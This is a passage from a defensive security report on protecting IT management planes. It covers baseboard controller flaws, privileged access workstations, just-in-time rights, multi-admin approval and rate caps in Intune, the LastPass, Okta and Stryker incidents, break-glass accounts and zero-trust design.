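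Even the figure of five minutes a year applies only to accidental failures. An intruder can attack both networks at once, and then the failures are not independent, however well the engineers have separated the cables.

### Attacks on the out-of-band network itself

An out-of-band network reaches almost every important machine in an organisation, so it is a valuable target. Its most exposed parts are often the baseboard controllers. A controller works independently of the server's operating system, so it remains useful after a crash, but security software on the server may not notice an intruder in the controller.

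In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw (CVE-2024-54085) in MegaRAC, controller firmware made by AMI. According to The Stack, manufacturers including HPE, Lenovo, Asus and Gigabyte use the firmware in servers. The controller skips the sign-in check for certain requests from the server it sits in, so an outsider could forge such a request and create an administrator account.

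On 25 June 2025, CISA added CVE-2024-54085 to its catalogue of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited (CISA, 2025). It was the first baseboard controller flaw listed there (Eclypsium, *A Historic First*). Federal agencies had until 16 July to fix it (NIST, *CVE-2024-54085*). CISA did not name the attackers or their victims, so the harm done is unknown.

Eclypsium, which sells protection against such attacks, warns that an intruder could install malicious firmware, permanently damage a server by raising its voltage, or keep it restarting indefinitely. The intruder might also spread from one controller across the management network and trap thousands of servers in restart loops that operators could end only by going to the machines. Eclypsium is describing what could happen, not an attack it observed. It adds that AI data centres depend on these controllers to monitor the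 power use and temperature of their processors.

AMI's flaw was one of many. In August 2026, runZero announced vulnerabilities in eight controller product lines, including those of Dell, HPE and Supermicro, and warned that some of the flaws might let intruders bypass network segmentation. Cisco disclosed a fault in its server controller that let an outsider sign in as administrator by sending a crafted password-change request.

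*A 13-year-old flaw* (Plumb, 2026) describes a search by researchers at the company Lava for controllers that anyone on the internet could reach. They found 36,872, according to SecurityBrief, and nearly 25,000 of these gave out material derived from passwords without requiring a login. An attacker can use that material to guess passwords offline, without triggering a lockout.

Keeping controllers off the internet removes the easiest route to them but does not make them safe. In *Lights Out*, a talk at the 2026 DEF CON security conference, Moore estimated that intruders could easily take over up to 30% of controllers on internal networks and up to 21% of those on the internet. These figures include controllers with weak or default passwords as well as those with software flaws. The internal figure comes from a private sample, which may not represent organisations in general.

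Some controllers that the network diagram shows as out-of-band actually share the server's ordinary network connection, which saves a cable and a switch port. This puts them on the production network, behind access rules written for the server, and makes them unreachable if that connection fails. Moore recommends a dedicated management port and a different username and password for every controller. Where possible, he would also give each controller its own VLAN so that an intruder in one cannot attack another.

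Isolation makes updates harder to deliver. Cisco says jump hosts should have no internet connection and should receive updates only offline. An organisation that neglects these updates may end up with an emergency network that is full of known flaws and protected only by its isolation. NSA therefore recommends patching the out-of-band network continually, testing each patch first, and checking the network's logs for unauthorised sign-ins and restarts.

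## Privileged access workstations

An out-of-band network keeps outsiders away from management equipment, but an intruder who controls an administrator's computer can use its access to get in. A privileged access workstation (PAW) is a locked-down computer that administrators use only for administration. It has no email or general web browsing, so an intruder has few ways to reach it.

### The clean source principle

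Microsoft's *Success criteria for privileged access strategy* bases this approach on the clean source principle, which requires everything a system's security depends on to be at least as trustworthy as the system itself. Anything that can control the system counts as a dependency, so if an office laptop can send commands to a firewall, the firewall is only as secure as the laptop.

The principle also applies to indirect control. Suppose an administrator manages a firewall from a well-protected laptop. An update server installs updates on the laptop, and a help-desk worker can reset the password of the person who runs that server. The help-desk worker's computer then indirectly controls the firewall. On a protection scale from 1 to 5, the firewall and laptop might score 5, the update server 4 and the help-desk computer 2. The firewall's real score is then 2, the lowest in the chain, and a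 better laptop for the administrator would not raise it.

According to Microsoft, most large organisations have many thousands of these control relationships, some of them circular. SpecterOps' *The Clean Source Principle and the Future of Identity Security* (2025) argues that companies constantly break the rule. SpecterOps promotes its own tool for mapping the chains, but its claim fits Microsoft's description. Microsoft recommends untangling the most important chains first. It exempts personal and partners' devices from the rule for ordinary office work, where the data is worth relatively little, but not for administration.

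### Browsing up and browsing down

Telecoms engineers traditionally ran their networks from the same computers they used for email and the web. A phishing email, a malicious website or an infected memory stick can therefore give an intruder control of a computer that configures the network. The UK National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) calls this arrangement "browse up", because the administrator uses a less trusted device to reach a more trusted system. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Telecommunications Security Code of Practice* (2026), which draws on the NCSC's technical work, tells UK telecoms companies to end this practice.

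Many administrators keep a second laptop for email. Another option is a "browse-down" arrangement, in which the administrator starts from the most trusted device, the PAW, and reads email in a window showing a remote desktop that runs elsewhere. If an attachment infects the remote desktop, the intruder controls that desktop but not the PAW, unless the software connecting the two has a flaw.

The protection is lost if the connection is reversed, so that the administrator reads email on the laptop and opens a remote session from it to a clean management machine. An intruder on the laptop can then watch the screen and type commands into the session. A jump host has the same weakness when people connect to it from office computers. Under the code, the jump hosts used to manage a network's most sensitive oversight systems should therefore accept connections only from PAWs.

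### How to build one

A PAW needs hardware that can detect tampering. Microsoft's *Securing devices as part of the privileged access story* lists technologies to look for, including a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), disk encryption and Secure Boot. A TPM is a chip that protects keys. When the computer starts, Secure Boot checks the signatures on the startup software while the TPM records a digital fingerprint of the software that runs. The TPM can then release the disk's key only if the fingerprints match those of approved software, so a thief who starts the computer from another disk can't read the data. The PAW can also send the fingerprints to a server that decides whether to let it connect (see "Zero-trust design for administration").

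The software needs a clean starting point as well. If an organisation prepares its PAWs on an infected office computer, it may copy the infection to all of them. The UK code recommends starting with one clean, standalone machine and building up from there. Microsoft starts with a new device that the manufacturer builds to the customer's specification. It considers reviewing every component's supply chain in detail worthwhile for organisations that face highly sophisticated attackers, but a lower priority than its other measures.

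An application allow-list then blocks every program that isn't on it. Antivirus software, by contrast, mostly looks for programs it recognises as harmful, so it may miss new ones. Microsoft's *Configure Privileged Access Workstations* recommends allowing only the trusted applications that staff use for administration. The UK code extends the block to unauthorised software libraries and to macros, the small programs inside documents. Users should not be administrators of their own PAWs, because they could then change these settings.

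Microsoft's configuration instructions say to block PAWs from the internet, but administrators of cloud services need the internet to reach their consoles. Microsoft's device guidance resolves this apparent conflict by distinguishing general browsing from visits to a few well-known administrative sites. The UK code similarly allows only essential services, such as updates, device settings and cloud consoles. This restriction also helps against phishing, because a PAW can't open a fake sign-in page that isn't on its list of allowed sites. This protection matters because the UK code accepts authenticator apps as a second proof of identity, and the codes those apps generate can be phished.

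Administrators also need separate accounts for privileged work. Their everyday accounts should have no privileges on the management plane, and ordinary accounts should not be able to sign in to a PAW. Microsoft once considered it safe for staff to use one identity everywhere because strict network boundaries limited the damage an intruder could do with a stolen one. After the company moved to the cloud, an intruder with such an identity might have reached all of its environments.

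A PAW needs upkeep. The code calls for critical security patches within 14 days and for logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. The PAW should record every imported file, who imported it, and when. Once a year, companies should rebuild the software on any workstation that can change their network oversight systems, to remove undetected malware.

The system that manages the PAWs needs the same protection as the PAWs themselves. If a company manages its PAWs and office laptops from the same Intune tenant, an intruder who takes over a powerful Intune account could install software on every PAW. Under the clean source principle, anyone who can change a PAW must work from a PAW. Someone therefore has to set up the first PAW by hand.

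### The UK telecoms code and outside administrators

The code covers telecoms companies with annual turnover of at least £50 million and gives them until 31 March 2027 to meet most of its PAW rules. It is guidance on how to meet legal duties, and a company may choose another method, but the regulator, Ofcom, can ask why. Ofcom can fine companies that breach the legal duties.

Many telecoms companies pay outside firms to run parts of their networks. The UK government's *Draft Revised Telecommunications Security Code of Practice* (2026), a log of changes to the code, shows that the 2022 version said these firms should "ideally" use the same security methods as the telecoms companies. The 2026 version drops "ideally".

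The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology makes the telecoms company responsible for enforcing this. Outside administrators must connect through an entry point that the company owns and runs, and each connection needs a support ticket or an approved change. The company decides what the administrators' accounts can do, records their access, and can have an individual removed. Its contract must also require the outside firm to report relevant security incidents within 48 hours of learning of them. New contracts have had to include these terms since March 2024 or March 2025, depending on the company's size, and all contracts must include them by 31 March 2027.

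An outside firm needs a logically independent PAW for each client, along with separate accounts and management environments. One physical computer could hold several of these isolated workstations, which saves money, but an intruder who takes over that computer may reach every client managed from it. For a firm whose technicians can shut down several national networks, separate computers for the largest clients would be worth the cost.

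### LastPass, 2022

LastPass makes a password manager, which stores customers' passwords in an encrypted vault. In August 2022 an intruder used a software engineer's company laptop to get into LastPass's development environment and steal source code and technical information. The intruder then used some of the stolen material to plan a second attack, on the company's cloud backups.

The intruder needed decryption keys that only four engineers could reach. According to LastPass's March 2023 account, the intruder exploited a flaw in a media program on one engineer's home computer to install a keylogger, which records what someone types. It captured the engineer's master password after the engineer had passed a multifactor check. The intruder then opened the engineer's company vault and copied the backup decryption keys.

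The backups included customers' vaults, in which passwords were encrypted under each customer's master password but website addresses were not. LastPass said its staff had trouble telling the intruder's activity from legitimate work because the intruder used valid credentials.

Following the clean source principle would have stopped this attack at the home computer. The vault gave access to the company's most sensitive backups, so LastPass should have let the engineer open it only on a PAW. An allow-list on the PAW would have blocked both the media program and the keylogger. But a PAW would not have been enough if the engineer could still have opened the vault on the home computer.

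The intruder could also have targeted another of the four engineers or looked for the same keys elsewhere. Making the keys work only from approved machines would have given LastPass a second barrier.

### Okta, 2023

Okta is an identity provider used by thousands of organisations. Between 28 September and 17 October 2023, an intruder viewed files belonging to 134 customers in Okta's customer support system. Some were recordings of web traffic that customers had sent to help Okta diagnose faults, and they contained session tokens. The intruder used tokens from these files to take over sessions at five customers.

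The intruder got in with the password of a service account (an account meant for programs) that could view and update support cases. Okta reported in November 2023 that an employee had signed in to a personal Google profile in Chrome on a company laptop, and that the service account's username and password had been saved to that Google account. Okta thought the intruder had most likely compromised either the Google account or one of the employee's personal devices, but did not establish which.

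A rule against personal accounts on computers used for administration would have prevented this leak. Okta later adopted a version of this rule, blocking personal Google profiles in Chrome on company laptops. A PAW would have had the same block from the start, but Okta might not have given one to someone working with support cases, because companies tend to see support systems as office software. Okta's support system contained tokens that could open customers' sessions, so under the clean source principle it needed the same protection as an administrator's console.

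A PAW also does not protect a service account whose stolen password works from other machines. The UK code addresses this with two newer measures. Each service account should be used for only one task and not belong to a person, and a secure system should store its credentials and change them often. Telecoms companies have until the end of 2029 to comply.

### What a workstation cannot stop

A PAW doesn't protect a console that intruders can reach some other way. The Cisco SD-WAN intruders exploited a flaw in the product's authentication, so they didn't need an administrator's computer. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gives another example, the 2021 theft of data on nearly 50 million T-Mobile customers. The attacker appears to have entered through test equipment exposed to the internet and then guessed the password on working servers.

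Management systems have to refuse connections from any computer that isn't a privileged access workstation (PAW). Microsoft's *Establish a privileged access strategy* calls this a "closed loop" that admits only trustworthy devices, accounts and intermediate systems. This restriction might have stopped someone from using the test equipment to guess passwords, but it would not fix a fault in the part of the console that checks connections.

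A PAW also can't stop someone who has copied a signing key from a server, because they can use the key without access to an administrator's computer. It makes it harder to steal keys through an administrator, as attackers did at LastPass, but it can't revoke keys that have already leaked.

Dishonest administrators are even harder to stop, because a PAW gives them a secure connection and lets them do whatever their accounts permit. Its logs may deter them or help investigators afterwards. To prevent a harmful command, an organisation has to limit when the account has administrative rights or require a second person's approval (see "Just-in-time rights and second-person approval").

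### Cost, workarounds and virtual substitutes

Many companies object to the cost of giving every administrator a second computer and running a separate system to manage and monitor these machines. The UK government's *Proposals to update the Telecommunications Security Code of Practice 2022*, its reply to a consultation on the new code, concedes that no off-the-shelf product fully solves the problem. Some companies found the PAW guidance too prescriptive, while others wanted more detail. The government dropped fixed intervals for some checks but kept the deadlines, arguing that most of the work should already be routine.

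The cost depends largely on how many people have powerful accounts, a number that a company can reduce before it buys any workstations. A small firm with two administrators can afford two extra laptops, though it may struggle to run a separate management system for them. Large organisations can deploy PAWs in quantity. In a September 2024 progress report on its Secure Future Initiative, a company-wide security programme, Microsoft said it had deployed more than 15,000 locked-down devices for production work in three months. That figure doesn't show what share of its administrators had one. The Australian Signals Directorate also recommends dedicated workstations, but its advice doesn't show how many organisations use them.

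A second objection is that strict controls drive people to unsafe shortcuts. An administrator who can't copy an error message to a search engine may retype it on another laptop, which is harmless, or may move the whole task to that laptop, which loses the PAW's protection. Microsoft warns that overly strict security pushes users outside approved systems. Under the UK code, companies should document what administrators need, provide a safe way to transfer files, and review the design every year for insecure workarounds. If staff avoid the PAW, the company should treat that as a design fault as well as a disciplinary matter.

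Emergencies create more pressure to bypass the rules, because a repair may have to wait if an administrator's only PAW breaks during an outage. The code lets companies suspend security requirements temporarily if they record why and for how long, and afterwards check that the suspension did not compromise the network. Keeping a spare PAW at each operations centre would make suspensions rarer.

Virtual workstations are the usual cheaper substitute for physical PAWs. Microsoft's *Deploy Cloud Privileged Access Workstations* suggests a hosted desktop in a tightly controlled cloud environment for organisations that can't afford them, but the UK government says dedicated physical PAWs are necessary.

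A hosted desktop can block email and general browsing, and it keeps the console's tokens off the administrator's laptop, where malware could easily copy them. But an intruder who controls the laptop can still record passwords and send commands while the session is open. Some vendors of privileged access management products, which broker administrators' connections, say their software can make up for a less secure device. Microsoft disagrees, citing its experience investigating incidents. A hosted desktop is a reasonable first step for a small company that would otherwise administer everything from office laptops, but a provider that can wipe or disconnect thousands of customers' machines should use physical PAWs.

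## Just-in-time rights and second-person approval

A privileged access workstation protects an administrator's session but does not reduce the account's powers. Just-in-time rights limit when an account has those powers, and second-person approval stops one account from using them alone. A cap on the number of machines a command can reach limits the damage if both controls fail.

### Standing, eligible and active rights

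A standing right is an administrative power that an account holds all the time. A technician with a standing right to wipe laptops can use it at 3 a.m. on a public holiday, and so can anyone who has stolen the account. An eligible right is one the account may request but can't yet use. The right becomes active once the system grants the request, and after a fixed time it becomes eligible again.

Microsoft's tool for this is Privileged Identity Management (PIM), part of Entra ID, the identity provider that Intune relies on. A technician who needs to work in Intune opens a list of eligible roles, picks one and requests it for, say, two hours. The identity provider should then require a fresh sign-in, because an intruder may have stolen the session already open in the browser. Next the technician enters a reason and, at some companies, a support ticket number.

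If the role requires approval, the request now waits. PIM emails all the approvers, as Practical 365's *Don’t Assign Privileged Roles without Oversight* describes, and the first to answer decides. A company can't require two people to approve, according to Microsoft's *Lab 26*, a training exercise. After approval the right becomes active, and PIM removes it automatically when the time runs out. Entra ID logs activations by default, SpecterOps notes, and PIM can alert other staff, who may notice an unexpected activation.

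Companies choose these checks role by role. Perez (2026), in *Hardening Intune*, a guide published by TrustedSec, recommends limiting each activation to one hour for a Global Administrator, with approval, and four hours for an Intune Administrator. He thinks it reasonable to let Intune Administrators activate their role without approval if they give a reason. Tenable's *5.3.5 (L1) Ensure approval is required for Privileged Role Administrator activation*, a check based on an industry benchmark, calls for approval and at least two named approvers for a role that can assign other roles. Only one approver has to respond to a request, so the second only provides cover when the first is away.

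PIM may do little if its settings are weak. Compass Security's *Common Entra ID Security Assessment Findings* (2026) includes weak PIM settings among the problems the firm commonly finds when it examines companies' systems. One easily overlooked weakness arises when people get a role through a group, because a help-desk worker may be able to reset the password of someone who is eligible for the role but hasn't activated it. Whoever controls the help-desk account could then sign in as that person and activate the role. Microsoft therefore recommends requiring approval for such activations.

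### How much exposure the time limit removes

Suppose a company has 20 administrators with standing rights. Over a year, their accounts are powerful for:

20 accounts × 24 hours × 365 days = 175,200 account-hours.

The company then makes the rights just-in-time, and each administrator activates them twice a week for two hours:

20 accounts × 2 activations × 2 hours × 52 weeks = 4,160 account-hours.

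That is 2.4% of the original figure. A session token stolen at a random moment would have about a 1 in 42 chance of carrying administrative powers. If all the activations fall within a 40-hour working week, a token stolen during those hours would have a 10% chance.

The benefit also depends on the thief not being able to activate the right. If activation takes only a password and a typed code, someone who has phished both can request the right at any hour, and the 2.4% means little. Either the fresh sign-in has to use something the thief can't copy, such as a security key, or another person has to approve the request.

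Neither check stops an intruder who is already on an administrator's computer. If activations are spaced evenly through the week, the intruder waits less than two days on average for the next one. The administrator then touches the security key, gives a true reason and gets approval for a legitimate request, and the intruder sends commands through the open session. Halving the length of each activation would halve the account-hours but barely delay this attack, so the administrator's computer needs its own protection (see "Privileged access workstations").

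Having fewer administrators also reduces exposure and makes it harder for attackers to find a computer worth infecting. Microsoft recommends fewer than five Global Administrators and fewer than ten privileged role assignments in total, so a company with 20 administrators would need to remove some before putting time limits on the rest.

### Approving the command

An approver who grants a right sees a request such as "Intune Administrator, two hours, monthly maintenance". Approving it allows everything the role permits during those two hours, including wiping the whole fleet. An approver who reviews each command sees what the administrator wants to do and to which machines. An intruder already on the administrator's computer can wait for a routine request to be granted and then use the role to wipe the fleet, but if commands are reviewed, the intruder has to persuade the approver that four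 thousand laptops need erasing.

Intune's version of this is Multi Admin Approval. Microsoft's *Use access policies to require multi admin approval* explains that a company chooses which kinds of change to protect and names a group of approvers for each. An administrator who requests a protected wipe has to enter a justification, and another administrator from the approver group accepts or rejects the request. If it is accepted, the first administrator has to return to the request and select "Complete" before the wipe can start. Nobody, including Global Administrators, can approve their own request.

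A company that requires a second administrator's approval only for wipes leaves an intruder with other ways to do similar harm. Reinhard (2026), in *Multi Admin Approval in Intune*, predicts that an attacker who can't wipe a device will try to retire it, which removes it from management, and will then turn to malicious scripts. He recommends requiring approval for every type of change the feature covers. When he wrote in April, it still did not cover app protection policies or the profiles that set up new Windows machines.

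Software was a larger gap because programs can sign in to Intune with their own credentials, and commands sent this way used to skip approval. An intruder who stole such a credential could have wiped devices without a second person's approval. *Intune Multi Admin Approval Now Enforced on Graph API Calls* (Reinhard, 2026) reports that Microsoft closed this gap in June 2026. A program's command now waits for a human approver, and programs can't approve anything themselves. Companies can exempt a program whose code they haven't updated, if a second administrator agrees. If an exempt program has permission to order wipes, its credential is again enough to wipe devices.

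Approval can be slow because Intune doesn't notify approvers of new requests. Microsoft suggests contacting them directly about urgent ones, and a request expires if nobody acts on it within three days. The delay is a nuisance when the change is a new app, but a serious problem when a laptop full of patient records has been stolen. Perez would appoint as approvers two or three senior administrators who don't do the daily Intune work, which gives some cover for holidays and makes it less likely that close colleagues approve each other's requests without checking them. A small firm may not have that many administrators. The tradeoff is different for an emergency halt, where delay itself may be the danger (see "False stops and blocked stops").

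### Caps on how many machines a command can reach

A help desk rarely needs to wipe more than a few devices an hour, but a saboteur needs to wipe thousands before anyone reacts. A cap on the rate of wipes therefore lets a technician erase a lost laptop immediately and interferes only when the rate is unusually high.

A cap can apply to each command or to a period of time. VMware, which used to make the management product now sold by Omnissa, documents a per-command cap on the number of devices for each action, which is high for a harmless request to report in and low for a wipe. Microsoft's *Use bulk device actions* describes a similar limit in the Intune console, where most bulk actions reach at most 100 devices.

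Limiting the number of devices per command does little by itself, because an intruder can repeat the command. At 100 devices per command, wiping 80,000 devices takes 800 commands. A script can easily send one every 13.5 seconds and finish in three hours.

The second kind of cap counts wipes over time. In the example in Omnissa's *Wipe Protection* (2026), the system holds all further wipes and deletions once more than 10 devices have been wiped within 20 minutes. It emails the administrators, who review the held commands, accept or reject them, and unlock the system. An intruder could avoid triggering the hold by wiping 10 devices every 20 minutes. At that rate of 720 a day, wiping 80,000 devices would take 111 days, and staff would start reporting blank laptops on the first morning.

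The system holds the commands before sending them, which matters because Microsoft Intune gives wipes priority over other pending actions, and a device ignores the rest. Defenders therefore can't protect a laptop by queueing a harmless action for it.

In Omnissa's product, administrators at the top level of the organisation set the cap and unlock the system, so an intruder with such an account could presumably raise the cap before wiping devices. A vendor could prevent this by enforcing the cap from its own plane and delaying any increase by a day. A school retiring 3,000 tablets in July, for example, can give a day's notice. Urgent security updates have to reach everyone quickly, so they need a much higher cap than wipes, but scripts can be as destructive as wipes and should have a low one.

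### The Stryker attack

On 11 March 2026 an intruder used Intune to wipe devices belonging to Stryker, an American surgical equipment maker with over 53,000 employees. A group calling itself Handala claimed responsibility, and public reporting cited by the law firm Alston & Bird links the group to Iran's intelligence ministry. The attack disrupted ordering, manufacturing and shipping, and Stryker's *Customer Updates* (2026) acknowledge that some patients who needed personalised implants had their operations rescheduled.

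Several widely repeated details come from one unnamed person who spoke to the news site BleepingComputer, whose report Fixed Intel reposted. Others come from the attackers.

| Claim | Who made it |
|---|---|
| The intruder wiped systems through Intune, leaving laptops, mobile devices and virtual servers unusable | Stryker, 16 March |
| The attack affected Stryker's Microsoft environment and misused legitimate management software | CISA, 18 March |
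| The intruder ran commands with a malicious file that hid the activity | Stryker, 23 March |
| The intruder took over an administrator account and created a new Global Administrator | Unnamed source |
| The intruder wiped nearly 80,000 devices between 5:00 and 8:00 a.m. UTC | Unnamed source |
| The attackers wiped more than 200,000 systems and stole 50 terabytes of data | Handala |

Stryker (2026) confirmed the method in a letter signed by its chief executive, but neither Stryker nor CISA gave the number of devices affected or explained how the intruder got in. Microsoft contributed to CISA's alert and, within days of the attack, published advice on securing Intune that didn't mention Stryker. The figure of 80,000 rests on a single anonymous account, but it is more credible than Handala's because the attackers had reason to exaggerate, and BleepingComputer reported that investigators had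 found no sign of the data theft the attackers also claimed.

Stryker said for over a week that there was no malware, before investigators from the security company Palo Alto Networks helped identify the malicious file, which couldn't spread by itself. Many summaries of the attack still repeat Stryker's original statement. ThaiCERT's *Stryker Hit by Cyberattack via Microsoft Systems* (2026), for example, describes the wipe as carried out without malware. The discovery doesn't change the explanation of how the devices were erased, but it suggests that the intruder had a foothold from which to work unseen. Stryker didn't disclose whether that foothold was on an administrator's computer.

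If the unnamed source is right, the wipe began when it was 1 a.m. at Stryker's headquarters in Michigan. A standing right would have worked at that hour with no further check. With just-in-time rights, the intruder would have had to pass a fresh sign-in or wait for a real activation, and if the rights also required approval, someone would have had to be asked in the middle of the night. But a single two-hour activation would have been long enough for most of the damage, because at the reported pace of nearly 27,000 devices an hour, about 53,000 would have been wiped. A threshold like the one in Omnissa's example would have stopped the wipe after about ten devices, provided the intruder couldn't lift it.

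Stryker did not say in its March updates whether the compromised account had standing rights or whether the company had turned on Multi Admin Approval, and neither did CISA. We can therefore say which protections would have made this attack harder, but not which of them Stryker lacked.

CISA issued its alert a week after the attack. It urged organisations to adopt least privilege and phishing-resistant sign-in, and to require a second administrator's approval for wipes, scripts, role changes and other high-impact actions. It also pointed them to Microsoft's guidance on PIM. CISA's *Enable Multiple Administrative Approval (MAA) for Access Policies* (2025) had recommended this approval requirement a year earlier, giving apps, scripts and the approval policies themselves as examples of what it could protect. The 2025 guidance also warned of delays, badly chosen approvers, and mistakes in the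 policies or in the resources they protect.

### Appointing one's own approver

Reinhard writes that Multi Admin Approval gives "zero protection against a compromised Global Admin account", which the intruder in the Stryker attack reportedly had. This statement, which Microsoft's documentation supports, fits the case better than his earlier claim in the same article that requiring approval for wipes would have stopped the attack "dead in its tracks".

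The rule requires a different administrator to approve a Global Administrator's wipe, but the approvers are the members of a group in the company's own directory. A Global Administrator can create a new account, add it to that group, then order the wipe from one account and approve it from the other. Microsoft offers a protected kind of group, called role-assignable, whose membership most administrators can't change, but its *Configure PIM for Groups settings* lists Global Administrator among the roles that can.

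The intruder can also take over an existing approver's account instead of creating a new one. According to Microsoft's table of password-reset permissions, a Global Administrator can reset the password of any other user, including an approver. A second sign-in factor on the approver's account would be a further obstacle, but Global Administrators can manage those factors too. Reinhard adds that a Global Administrator can change the approval policies directly. Microsoft lists such changes among the actions that can require a second administrator's approval, but an intruder who has appointed an approver can also meet that requirement.

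PIM has the same weakness. A Global Administrator can change the rules for activating a role, according to the 2024 version of Microsoft's instructions, and so could switch off the approval requirement. Approvers are also targets, because an intruder who takes over an approver's account can approve an activation requested from another account, so they need the same protected computers and security keys as the people whose requests they review.

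Second-person approval is still useful despite these limits. It blocks the many intruders who steal an account that can wipe devices but can't manage approvers, and it catches honest mistakes. Even an intruder with full control has to create or take over a second account and use it to approve the requests, and each step adds log entries that might alert someone. Perez recommends an alert for roles assigned outside PIM, which should fire when an intruder creates a new Global Administrator directly. Such an alert helps only if the person who receives it can act within minutes, from an account the intruder can't disable.

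Approval can restrain the most powerful account only if the approver is independent of it. The requester must not be able to appoint approvers, reset their credentials or change the rule that requires them. An approver from another company wouldn't be enough if a Global Administrator could still add a second, more compliant approver to the group. The list of approvers has to be kept where the requester can't edit it, such as in a separate directory with its own administrators.

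A customer can't arrange this inside a single Intune tenant, where one role ranks above all others. It can only give that role to few people and make it hard to activate. A manufacturer or service provider that builds its own management plane can keep approvers' accounts in a second directory and have the command server refuse any mass wipe not signed with a key held there. An intruder would then have to take over both directories or the command server.

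### Break-glass accounts

All these checks can lock out the people they are meant to protect. The identity provider may be down, the approvers may be asleep, or a badly written sign-in rule may reject every administrator at once. With Multi Admin Approval, if a company protects role changes before giving the approver group its role, nobody can approve the change that would assign it. Microsoft's solution is to delete the policy that protects roles, fix the assignments and create the policy again.

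A break-glass account lets people sign in when the normal method fails. It holds its rights permanently, and the company exempts it from at least some of the rules that could lock people out. The network equivalent is the local account that lets an engineer sign in to a router when the multifactor service is unreachable.

An insider can also cause a lockout. In 2023 an engineer at Messer North America cut off the other administrators' access to the company's network in New Jersey, in an attack that included a demand for $750,000. Topping (2026), in *Messer North America engineer sentenced for New Jersey network sabotage*, reports a 32-month prison sentence and court records describing plans to target thousands of computers. A break-glass account would help against such an insider only if the insider couldn't disable it. In Entra ID, a hostile Global Administrator can reset another Global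 Administrator's password, so an emergency account in the same tenant protects well against outages but poorly against sabotage. Stryker also wrote that its teams had to "regain access" to its systems, but didn't explain what access they had lost.

Break-glass accounts also bring back the standing rights that PIM removed. If the company with 20 administrators keeps two of them, they are powerful for:

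2 accounts × 24 hours × 365 days = 17,520 account-hours.

This is more than four times the 4,160 account-hours of all ordinary administrators combined, and raises the total from 2.4% to 12.4% of the original exposure. The hours aren't equally dangerous, because an unused account has no open session to steal. But if staff routinely use a break-glass account to save time, it loses that advantage and becomes an ordinary standing account with fewer checks.

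Perez recommends giving these accounts security keys and storing the keys in a safe, with the other emergency credentials in a sealed envelope. He warns against keeping the credentials in a password manager on a device that Intune controls, since an attack like the one on Stryker would wipe the device, including the credentials. For the same reason, he suggests leaving at least one recovery workstation out of Intune. Companies should rehearse the whole recovery at least once a year.

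His instructions also show why the accounts are a weak point. He would exempt them from the rule that forces administrators to use phishing-resistant sign-in, so that a mistake in the rule can't lock everyone out. The rule then no longer guarantees that anyone using the account has the key from the safe, so the company has to remove weaker sign-in methods from the account and treat every use as an alarm. Microsoft's advice of March 2026 calls for a documented emergency path and a review of every change made through it.

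One emergency account may not be enough, because even a Global Administrator needs a second administrator to approve protected changes. A company can keep two emergency ("break-glass") accounts, one to request changes and one to approve them, with their keys in different safes and no one able to open both. This preserves second-person approval during an emergency, but two people must reach two safes before a protected change can go through.

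## Zero-trust design for administration

Just-in-time rights and second-person approval depend on a system that can identify who is making a request. Zero trust is a way of designing that system. It checks every request against identity, device and policy, wherever the request comes from, so an engineer in the operations centre has to pass the same checks as one in a hotel.

*Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), written for NIST, gives the standard definition of zero trust. In older designs, a firewall guarded the edge of the network, and an intruder who got past it could move around inside with little resistance. Zero trust assumes that an intruder is already inside and aims to "minimize uncertainty in enforcing accurate, least privilege per-request access decisions". According to the paper, eliminating that uncertainty is impossible.

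### Decision points and enforcement points

A policy decision point decides whether to allow a request, and a policy enforcement point opens or closes the connection accordingly. The decision point consists of a policy engine, which makes the decision, and a policy administrator, a software component that sends the resulting instructions to the enforcement point.

An enforcement point is often a gateway, such as the one BOD 23-02 accepts in front of a router's management interface. It cannot control what happens behind it. If one gateway guards a room of 200 routers, anyone who gets through can try to access all 200. Rose and colleagues compare this to an airport, where passengers and staff mix freely once they are past security. They therefore recommend placing enforcement points as close as possible to what they protect.

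### One request, step by step

Suppose an engineer wants to change a setting on a router behind a gateway. She works from a privileged access workstation (PAW) that runs a small agent program. The agent sends her request to the policy administrator, which passes it to the policy engine.

The engine checks several sources. A database of accounts shows whether she may manage this router and how she proved her identity. A database of machines shows whether the workstation belongs to the company and has the latest patches. The router's access rules may require a security key and a PAW. Activity logs show whether she usually does this kind of work at this hour, and a threat feed shows whether her workstation has contacted a server that attackers use.

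The engine then combines these signals, and the method matters. One kind of engine requires every condition to hold, while another adds up a score. Suppose a scoring engine gives 50 points for a valid sign-in, 30 for a known workstation, 10 for a usual location and 10 for a usual hour, and allows any request with at least 65. A thief who has copied the engineer's session and connects from a nearby address during office hours scores:

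50 + 10 + 10 = 70 points.

For administration, a rule that always requires a known workstation is safer because it blocks an attacker who uses stolen credentials from an unknown computer. The rule will sometimes lock out an engineer whose laptop has broken.

If the engine approves the request, the policy administrator creates credentials for the session and configures the gateway to accept a connection from the engineer's workstation. The agent and the gateway open an encrypted connection, and she changes the setting. If security software reports malware on her workstation during the session, the engine can withdraw its approval and the policy administrator can have the gateway cut the connection.

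NIST's definition refers to per-request decisions, but its more detailed principles call for access to be granted per session and allow the check to have happened "sometime recently". A gateway that handles only connections can't distinguish a routine change from a command that shuts down every port on the router. To stop such a command, the company needs a gateway that can inspect commands, or a second person's approval.

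### What zero trust adds to isolation

Network isolation treats everyone on the management network alike. Zero trust can block an intruder who has reached that network but has no approved workstation, and it can end a session when the risk changes. It also works for cloud consoles, which a customer can't put on a closed network.

Zero-trust design doesn't repair faulty software, and the gateway is software that may have faults too. It also doesn't provide a second path when the network fails. An out-of-band network that relies on a policy engine in the office data centre becomes useless when that data centre goes down. Rose and colleagues list denial of service and subversion of the decision process among the threats to a zero-trust system. Someone who can edit the policy engine's rules can grant themselves access, so the engine is part of the management plane and needs the same protection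 as the consoles behind it.

Zero trust also relies on some isolation. In NIST's model, the policy components exchange instructions over a channel separate from the one that carries application data.

### Can identity checks replace separate networks?

Google is the best-known company to stop relying on a trusted internal network. In 2014 it described moving its internal applications onto the internet and checking each user and device. In its 2022 zero-trust strategy, the US government similarly told agencies to make at least one internal system safely usable over the internet without a VPN.

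Supporters of zero-trust administration argue that a closed network encourages false confidence. The KA-SAT attacker moved from a "trusted management segment" to the systems that sent commands to the modems. Separate networks are also expensive, and they do little for staff whose tools are all in the cloud. A small company may get more protection from security keys and device checks than from a management network that nobody has time to maintain.

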